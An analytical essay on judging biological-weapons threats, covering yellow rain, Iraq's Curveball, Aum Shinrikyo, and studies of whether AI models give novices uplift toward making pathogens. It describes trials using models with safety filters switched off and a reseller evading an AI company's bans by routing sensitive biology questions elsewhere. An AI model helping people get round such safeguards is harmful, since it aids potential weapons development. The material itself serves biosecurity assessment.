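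These symptoms did not match any known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, suggested that they resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. A laboratory in Minnesota reported three of these toxins on leaves and stems from Cambodia and none on a comparison sample. Haig made his accusation two months after Watson proposed her theory. In February 1982 the intelligence agencies jointly called the case "thoroughly convincing", though they conceded they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role. The United Nations sent investigators, but Laos and Vietnam kept them away from the alleged sites and they reached no firm conclusion.

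In January 1982, shortly before the agencies gave that judgement, a British government scientist had looked at samples under a microscope and found mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added it to carry the toxins into people's lungs. Meselson and several colleagues had a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from local plants, and its grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them. Neighbouring spots on one leaf contained different mixtures of pollen, which would be odd for a manufactured weapon. In 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists watched swarms in Thailand produce yellow showers while flying almost too high to see.

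The evidence of toxins also weakened. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British scientists tested about 70 samples, including parts of some that had tested positive in Minnesota, and also found none. Canadian scientists detected the toxins in the blood of 5 out of 270 Thais who had not reported any attack, which suggested that people might be getting them from mouldy food. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed the records of 217 interviews and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

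Defenders of the accusation replied that many samples had waited months for testing, and a US Navy researcher found that the toxins can disappear from a leaf in less than a week. The defenders also pointed out that reports of attacks often matched independent intelligence about military operations. The delay could explain why later tests found nothing, but it does not make the first positive results more reliable. The reports would also match military operations if frightened villagers had connected real bombing or tear gas with an illness that had another cause.

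The US government had still not withdrawn its accusation about South-East Asia when Tucker wrote in 2001. Bees explain the yellow spots much better than a weapon does. This explanation does not rule out the use of other chemicals, but investigators never recovered a contaminated shell or bomb, so the claim about toxins was probably a false alarm.

The sources that persuaded the agencies were less independent than they looked. Refugee accounts, laboratory results and secret intelligence had all seemed to support the same conclusion. But nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong army, and interviewers often failed to separate what people had seen from what they had heard. The toxin theory also gave officials a reason to treat the refugees' varied symptoms as one illness.

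The yellow rain affair may also have undermined the correct warning about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think the weakness of the yellow rain case probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since the same agencies had made both accusations.

### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of suspicious imports, and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres and had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

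The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The table, based on the WMD Commission's account, shows how the American judgement changed.

| Date | American judgement | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Iraq was hiding parts of its programme but would probably wait before producing more | Iraq's admissions |
| 1999 | Iraq was probably continuing to develop and produce biological agents | Past deception and the lack of inspectors |
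| December 2000 | One credible source suggested that Iraq had produced agents, but the agencies could not confirm it | Curveball |
| October 2001 | Iraq was still producing at least three agents | Curveball |
| October 2002 | Iraq had biological weapons, and its programme was larger and more advanced than before 1991 | Curveball, with a few supporting reports |

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and would not let the CIA question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon circulated almost 100 of his reports, which described laboratories on trucks that Iraq could move to evade inspectors.

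There were several reasons to doubt Curveball. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of people who invent information. Later that year, a German official privately warned a senior CIA officer that he might be a fabricator. The officer's division argued against relying on him, but the CIA's weapons analysts found his reports detailed and technically sound, and their view prevailed.

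The October 2002 estimate did not disclose how heavily its claims about mobile laboratories relied on one man. It cited multiple sources for them, but the other three had supplied only one report each. The Pentagon had already labelled one of the three a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. The estimate expressed "high confidence" in its conclusion about biological weapons, but the Commission thought the agencies had not properly explained that phrase.

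On 5 February 2003 the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He also held up a small vial to show how little anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts over Curveball. Senior CIA officials disagree about who told whom. The deputy director said he did not remember anyone telling him that Curveball might be a fabricator. The director denied discussing Curveball on the night before the speech, and said he had heard of no concerns about Curveball until well after the main fighting in Iraq had ended.

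The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and probably its remaining bulk agent by 1992. It found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. Two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as such laboratories were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

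### How one error led to another

The Commission concluded that the earlier underestimate had influenced the later mistake. Analysts knew that Iraq had deceived them before, so they treated missing evidence as a sign of further deception. When satellite imagery did not show a mobile laboratory, analysts assumed that Iraq had hidden it and suggested that the wall at Curveball's site might be a temporary structure meant to fool them. A CIA memorandum cited inspectors' years of fruitless searches as an indication that the laboratories were well hidden.

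After being deceived, analysts reasonably started with a higher base rate. Their mistake was to stop lowering the probability when searches failed. Suppose they thought there was a 60% chance that a hidden laboratory existed, and that inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding it in any year. If inspectors search for five years and find nothing, the probability should fall to about 33%. It should fall less if the laboratory is harder to find. But an empty search can never make the laboratory more likely to exist, because inspectors are certain to find nothing if there is no laboratory.

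The earlier error cannot explain everything, because the agencies had known since 1995 how badly they had underestimated Iraq, yet they were still expressing uncertainty in 2000. Their judgement hardened only after Curveball's reports arrived. The old mistake probably made them readier to believe him, but without him they might still have said only "probably". One senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little left of its chemical weapons programme, until the reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way.

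Better surveillance added to the false alarm about Iraq. American satellites more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had expanded. When they saw more trucks at ammunition depots, they concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Much of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from taking more pictures.

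The approach of war also influenced analysts, who said they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. The Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence for political reasons, but the Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the Commission's mandate covered only the agencies' performance and not policymakers' conduct. The Commission wanted officials to push analysts harder, and the critics replied that too much pushing by the White House might have caused the problem. Because all these influences acted at once, nobody can say how much of the error came from overcorrecting for the earlier one.

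### Aum Shinrikyo and hands-on skill

While governments worried about Iraq and the Soviet Union, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo was trying, almost unnoticed, to make biological weapons. Its leader had predicted the end of the world, and it had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it released what its members believed was deadly anthrax in Tokyo. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the strain was harmless and the spraying equipment kept failing. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not recognise the releases as attacks.

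The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. It used sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, but the police at first suspected a local resident. On 20 March 1995 the sect released the gas on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The police raided the sect's buildings two days later. The authorities plainly failed to anticipate the underground attack. They had also missed the anthrax releases years earlier, which showed the sect's intent but left no victims for doctors or police to investigate.

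Why the sect failed with biology matters for judging later threats. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines its weapons work, drawing on interviews with members, some on death row. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a properly trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

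Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of past weapons programmes, extend this point to threat assessments in general. They argue that analysts tend to assume that anyone with the right equipment, microbes and scientific papers can make a weapon, because these things can be counted. But much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from colleagues and which a team can lose when its members leave. A programme also needs managers who keep the right specialists together and let them learn from one another's mistakes. Secrecy makes this harder, so hiding a programme can also make it less likely to succeed.

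The Iraq case offers some support. American contractors built a version of the equipment that Curveball had described and found that it worked, which the CIA counted in his favour. The test showed that the design was possible, but not that Iraq had a team using it. Investigators discredited his story by checking his claims about people. The engineers he named as designers had never heard of him, and his former supervisors said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project had begun. Before the war, though, American analysts had no way to interview these people.

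Skill and organisation are hard to observe from a distance, so the argument is less useful for warning. Vogel, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, warns that AI data-analysis tools will not solve this problem, because they cannot assess tacit skill and are poor at inferring intent.

The other cases suggest a reply to Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The Soviet Union assembled the necessary people and kept them working for about two decades. Before 1991 Iraq made about 30 times as much agent as American intelligence had thought possible, although it had only a small biotechnology industry. An analyst who had lowered the estimate for either country because it seemed to lack skill would have made that estimate even less accurate.

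Small groups can also keep trying. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum Shinrikyo. An attacker who already has the skill does not need to build a team. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had acted alone, though a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence could not prove this by itself.

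The need for hands-on skill is a real obstacle, and it probably explains why Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax. But it protects the public only while attackers lack experienced people and cannot get the skill another way. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI could supply that skill.

### What so few cases can prove

Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax: Aum Shinrikyo's programme, which failed, and the letters of 2001, which killed people. The two are not comparable, since Aum was a sect learning as it went and the attacker behind the letters was probably an expert. Even if they were comparable, one success in two attempts would give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 1% to 99%.

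The known cases are also unrepresentative. They exclude programmes that stayed secret and groups that gave up before anyone noticed. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attacks might still be unknown if the sect had not gone on to use sarin. Accurate judgements also attract less attention than disasters. The WMD Commission found some solid successes alongside the failures, but few people outside the intelligence agencies remember the successes. The record therefore cannot show whether analysts miss threats more often than they imagine them.

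The case of Biopreparat alone is enough to show that nobody can safely assume a large programme would be noticed. Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows that money, scientists and intent do not guarantee a working biological weapon. To learn how often analysts are wrong, however, researchers would need a full set of dated estimates, including those for countries that turned out to have no programme, and most of those estimates remain secret.

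## The early signs of AI-enabled biological capability and what each can show

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can supply the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They have also measured what AI models know about biology, used AI to design viruses, searched chatbot records for misuse and asked experts for forecasts.

How useful this evidence is depends on whether the concern is that AI will help novices or that it will extend what experts can do. Strong evidence of one danger may be irrelevant to the other.

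### Exam questions

In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions cover laboratory methods and why an experiment might have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists working within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

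Scores in 2026 are higher. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best on this test, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. These figures cover only the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need pictures, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 score. On a similar test about work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and the median expert scored below 31%.

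The experts scored low partly because of how the test was marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. On a question with six statements, someone with an 80% chance of judging each one correctly will get the whole question right about 26% of the time. Someone with a 91% chance will get it right about 57% of the time. A modest advantage in knowledge therefore produces a large advantage in score. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026).

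A model that could guide a novice through laboratory work would almost certainly do well on these tests. But a model could do well without being much use to a novice, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and a novice may not know what to ask. Suppose a high score is 96% likely if the model could guide a novice and 60% likely if it could not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a high score would raise a 20% probability that the model could guide a novice to only about 29%. A low score would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 (4% divided by 40%) and cut the same 20% probability to about 2%.

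On these assumptions, the tests were always more useful for reassurance than for warning, and they no longer provide reassurance. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models went from below the expert score on the virology test to comfortably above it within a year. Even downloadable models now beat the experts, so another high score adds very little information.

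Some newer tests require a model to complete a task on a computer. Chan and colleagues report that every AI system tested on ABC-Bench, a set of such tasks, beat the median expert at work such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model can do most of the tasks by writing code, whereas a biologist would more naturally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. The experts had doctorates in biology and at least two years' programming experience, and other kinds of expert might have scored differently.

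### Plans and computer tasks

Uplift depends on what people can do with a model, so researchers have also run trials with human participants. In January 2024, OpenAI published one as a step towards an early-warning system. One hundred people worked on questions about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance. RAND likewise found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

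By 2025 at least one developer, Anthropic, was getting a different result. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet.

The models had improved in the meantime, which is the obvious explanation. But the graders were reading documents, and language models are good at writing thorough, plausible ones. A plan can earn marks for a step that its writer could never carry out. Better plans are therefore only weak evidence that AI helps attackers, because they are fairly likely even if it doesn't.

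Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by using questions with known answers. They gave 57 novices various biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and correct answers became a little over three times as common. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts.

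On most of the tests, however, an AI model working alone did better than the people using it. In a test of molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%. Much of the uplift may reflect how often people copied the model's answer. To that extent, the trial measures the same thing as exams given to the models alone.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the scientific paper on which the problem was based. People without AI scored 58%, and people with it scored 53%. The researchers suspect that having the paper turned the task from a search for information into a reading exercise, although an omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result.

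Reflection AI's trial of its Beam model shows that low scores can be hard to interpret. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined total.

The trial could only compare the two models because everyone in it used AI, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. The median score of zero also offers limited reassurance, since a single capable attacker could be enough. If one of ten users does well, the true share of users who would do well could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The person who scored 56 may have had unusual ability or luck, and a larger trial could measure how often such scores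 occur.

### Hands-on skill

Laboratory trials are more direct evidence of whether AI helps novices, because they test whether a novice can do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted some basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. That left little room for AI to help, so the pilot would probably have found no uplift even if the model was useful. The pilot is better evidence that, for basic procedures at least, lack of experience may be a smaller obstacle than many people had supposed.

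*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have finished with or without ChatGPT, a random split would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference between the groups.

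Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the participants. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later version used in the trial seemed not to make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together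 resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals, a stocked laboratory, and training in safety and AI use, but no other instructions.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

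That result is weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. It would therefore have missed a doubling 64% of the time. If AI had made no difference, the trial would have found nothing about 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.67 (64/95). Someone who began by thinking a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation lowers the probability from 50% to about 22%.

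Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from somewhat reducing a novice's chance of success to more than doubling it, though a benefit is more likely than not. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

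The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would provide, because the same people took part throughout and anyone who dropped out at one step also missed the ones after it. An analysis that took the sequence into account estimated the probability that AI helped people to progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The trial's results complicate the argument about tacit knowledge. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow human cells, far more than the organisers expected, although the task should favour experienced people because it takes sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA. They had to choose the right materials from a long list, and the models often gave them wrong answers.

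Part of the difficulty was thus a lack of correct information, and there are signs that better models can supply it. By late 2026, according to Reflection AI, three open-weight models had succeeded at every attempt on a related DNA-design task from ABC-Bench. This removes one reason to expect novices using those models to fail at the laboratory work, but it doesn't prove that they would finish it.

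Other findings support the view that some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Participants with access to AI also found it less helpful by the end of the trial than in the second week.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The organisers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Half of the participants had studied a biological science. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models.

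Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis, which argues that studies like this one understate the risk and that current models can accurately guide a user through difficult virus work. Accurate guidance is necessary for uplift, but it doesn't show how many novices could follow it.

AI might also bypass the need for manual laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that used AI to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. They also report that scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. Such equipment is most useful to organisations that already have money and trained staff. For a lone novice, finding and running it would be another obstacle.

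Evidence of uplift stays current longer than evidence of no uplift. If a trial had clearly shown that mid-2025 models helped novices produce a virus, the finding would probably hold for later and better models too. A failure to find uplift applies only to the models tested. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the experiment ended, and developers have released several generations of models since.

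### Viruses designed with AI

For experts, the most striking evidence comes from biological design tools. Researchers have used two such tools, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, basing the designs on a small natural phage. Sixteen worked in laboratory tests, and Chan and colleagues describe these sixteen as substantially different from known viruses.

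Before this, scientists had used AI to design single proteins, which cannot reproduce. A working virus needs many parts that work together. If AI were going to help experts design dangerous viruses, success with a small phage would be a likely early step, but researchers would probably reach that step even if the method never worked for anything larger. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can design a simple virus and much weaker evidence that it could design a harmful one.

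A virus that could cause a major outbreak would have to multiply in human cells, spread between people, cause disease and escape existing immunity. A novel genome does not guarantee any of these abilities. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which scientists had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked.

Later studies differ on how far the tools can go. Some found that sequences from Evo 2 often lacked features of natural genomes, such as long-range organisation. Another group found that the viable phages stayed within a narrow range of known relatives. This suggests that the tools vary existing viruses more than they invent new ones, although a variation on a dangerous virus could also be dangerous.

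The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later gave a version of the model a modest ability to recognise certain variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. An analyst therefore can't treat gaps in a published model's abilities as permanent, especially if anyone can download the model.

Counting design tools is less informative. One survey in Chan and colleagues' review found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. A boom in drug discovery would produce the same growth. The survey also found that 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which affects who could use them but does not show whether anyone is misusing them.

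None of this makes it much more likely that novices are dangerous, unless chatbots learn to run the design tools for them. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working by itself, has already designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. An analyst might next look for trials in which untrained people use a chatbot with design tools to make something harmless that they could not have made otherwise.

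### What people ask the models to do

Tests and experiments measure what people could do, while AI companies can see part of what their customers are doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic calls the users working scientists and does not assert that any intended harm.

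In the first case, a company resold AI model access to life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. One request concerned a grant application for research at a military institute into changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. In the other cases, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, a customer of another reseller had Claude write a grant application about poxviruses, and two projects with mostly medical aims used AI to study or redesign toxins.

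Anthropic gives weight to the users' attempts to hide. But Claude is not available in these countries, so a scientist there must hide her location even to use it for translation. Harmless and harmful users there are equally likely to do this, so hiding a location has a likelihood ratio of about one. A researcher in one of the toxin projects also asked Claude to keep its progress reports vague about which substances were involved. That request is more suspicious, though scientists sometimes guard unpublished work.

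The subject matter is also dual-use. Researchers who study how viruses become more dangerous may be hiding weapons work, as Biopreparat did, or trying to recognise a natural threat early.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The search did not cover all of Claude's users, so it can't show how common such work is among them. To learn whether the dual-use projects were unusual, an analyst would need the same count for universities and military laboratories in the United States and Europe. If a similar share of their work had such potential, the finding would have almost no diagnostic value.

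The five cases cannot replace that comparison, because the company picked them for being notable. They are good evidence that some scientists at these institutions want American models enough to evade restrictions, and they show what help the scientists received. In the bird flu case, the company's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, a newer model drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. That would save an expert time, but producing a virus would take much more work.

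A request that would help someone build a weapon but had little use in medicine would be much stronger evidence of intent than a request with both uses. Anthropic points out that sophisticated users would avoid making such requests. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has a weapons programme.

This kind of evidence can quickly become outdated. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the reselling platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days. The platform also began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' models, so Anthropic's records would have contained fewer of them even if the research continued unchanged.

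### Forecasts

Experts can combine all this evidence in a forecast, and the Cambridge laboratory trial offers a rare chance to check such a forecast. Before the results were known, a companion study asked specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, what share of participants would complete the core sequence. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group.

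The forecasters badly underestimated the difficulty of the work. The 27% success rate they predicted would have meant about 21 successes in a group of 77 people, but there were four. They may still have been right about the relative benefit of AI. Their figures implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and Hong and colleagues' result for the core sequence is compatible with any ratio from 0.24 to 2.62.

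A forecast is most useful when the forecasters know something the analyst doesn't. In 2025 anyone following the field would have known that models were beating experts on biology tests. An expert impressed by those scores would have predicted uplift whether or not AI helped novices in a laboratory. An analyst who has already considered the scores should therefore give the forecast little extra weight, unless the forecasters also drew on their own experience of teaching beginners or of past weapons programmes.

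Forecasts of an actual attack are even harder to check. Suppose experts put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 1% a year. If they were right, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without one. If the true figure were 0.1% a year, that chance would be 99%. Ten years without an attack would therefore do little to show which figure was right, even though one is ten times the other.

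Predictions about capability can be tested sooner. A prediction such as "an open model will beat virologists on this test by 2028" can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and it may come true within months. Analysts should note when forecasters made their estimates and which models they had seen, because a risk estimate that depends on a future capability needs revising as soon as that capability arrives.

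### The absence of a known attack

The lack of a known AI-enabled attack is stronger evidence against a real danger the more attacks such a danger would have caused by now. Suppose a real danger would mean a 5% chance each year of an attack that the public learned about and could connect to AI. Three years without such an attack would then be 86% likely, compared with almost certain if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio is about 0.86, which lowers a 20% probability of danger to 18%.

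If a real danger meant a 50% chance of an attack each year, three years without one would lower the probability that the danger is real from 20% to about 3%. The lack of attacks is therefore good evidence against the view that AI has already made biological weapons easy for many people, but poor evidence against the view that AI has somewhat increased a small risk.

Attacks can also go unnoticed, as Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax releases did. Even if investigators recognised an attack, they might never learn whether the attacker had used a model on a private computer. Models were also weaker during most of the years without a known attack. Observation has to start again with each more capable model, so a long record without attacks provides little evidence about a system released last month.

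### Signs that are not independent

The exam results and the trials on computers both depend heavily on SecureBio. It designed the virology test and ABC-Bench, supplied the expert scores for several of the other tests, and employed some of the researchers on Zhang and colleagues' trial, which used the same tests. Any flaw in how SecureBio writes questions or recruits experts could therefore affect all of these results.

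If an analyst starts with a 20% probability of danger and treats high scores on four biology tests as independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, she will raise her estimate to 62%. If the four tests all measure the same knowledge, they count as one sign, and her estimate should be 29%. The correct figure is probably between the two, nearer 29%.

Some of these sources are also linked in less obvious ways. Hong and colleagues chose models for their laboratory trial partly because of their scores on the virology test. Anthropic reported both its own planning trial and the misuse cases, and it co-sponsored the Cambridge trial through an industry body. Reviews such as Chan and colleagues' restate results from many of these studies, so they should not count as further evidence.

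Laboratory trials, phage experiments and records of use are more independent of one another because they can go wrong in different ways. A badly written exam question doesn't affect whether a virus is viable, and a company's choice of which cases to report doesn't affect how many novices grow healthy cells. Clear results from two of these sources would deserve much more weight than another round of exam scores.

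With no past AI-enabled attack to measure against, the levels of diagnosticity in the table are rough judgements.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Diagnosticity | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model outscores experts on biology questions | The model has learned facts that a novice could not use | Low, though a low score would be reassuring | Within months |
| Novices with AI write better plans or solve more problems on a computer | They copy the model's answers and could not do the laboratory work | Low to moderate, and partly a copy of the exam results | Within months |
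| Novices with AI do better in a laboratory | Chance, or tasks much easier than making a weapon | High for a large, clear difference, but low for the small or uncertain ones found so far | A finding of no uplift dates within a year, but a finding of uplift lasts |
| AI designs a working virus that infects bacteria | The method works only for small, well-studied viruses | Moderate for experts, very low for novices | The achievement lasts, but its apparent limits may not |
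| Scientists hide their location while using AI for dual-use research | The model is unavailable in their country | Very low for harmful intent, high for demand | Within days or weeks, once users change accounts or models |
| Experts forecast a growing risk | They are relying on the same test scores | Low once the analyst has counted those scores | With each major model or trial |
| Nobody knows of an AI-enabled attack | A real but modest danger would seldom have produced one yet | Low as evidence of safety | With each more capable model |

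## Putting uncertain judgements into words and numbers

After weighing the evidence for a threat, an analyst has to tell other people how probable it is. Ordinary words can do this badly, as Sherman Kent, a historian working on the CIA's national estimates, discovered in 1951. He and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. When a State Department official asked what they meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

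Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they approved the sentence. Although they had debated the text and thought they agreed, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The attack never came, but the sentence would have looked reasonable whether or not it had.

Kent wanted to tie each phrase to a range of probabilities. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. He called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and those on his own side "mathematicians".

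### The official scales

American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015. British analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick, with approximate figures.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
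| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps, so an analyst with an estimate of 22% has to decide which way to round it. The same word can also cover different ranges on the British and American scales. For example, a probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

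Both scales are coarse at the low end, where many people would place a catastrophic attack. A British analyst would describe probabilities of 0.1% and 4% with the same words, "remote chance". In the earlier example of the security service, the hospital alert was worth issuing only if the probability was above 1%, so the service would issue it at 4% but not at 0.1%.

A probability estimate should also state the period it covers. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) sets out the British government's scale, which runs from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely "in the near future"). In May 2026 the level was "severe", the second highest, which means that an attack is highly likely. Because "severe" has no time limit, a year without an attack would not prove it wrong.

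### Why confidence is separate

Analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone asked whether a candidate will win a two-way election abroad might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because she knows nothing about either candidate. One newspaper article could change her election estimate a lot, but it would not change the estimate for the coin.

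People often confuse confidence with probability. A reader who sees "we assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only the word "high". Directive 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The October 2002 American intelligence estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but readers could not tell from the phrase how much of the evidence came from one man.

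Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much new information might change that probability. In a survey experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision.

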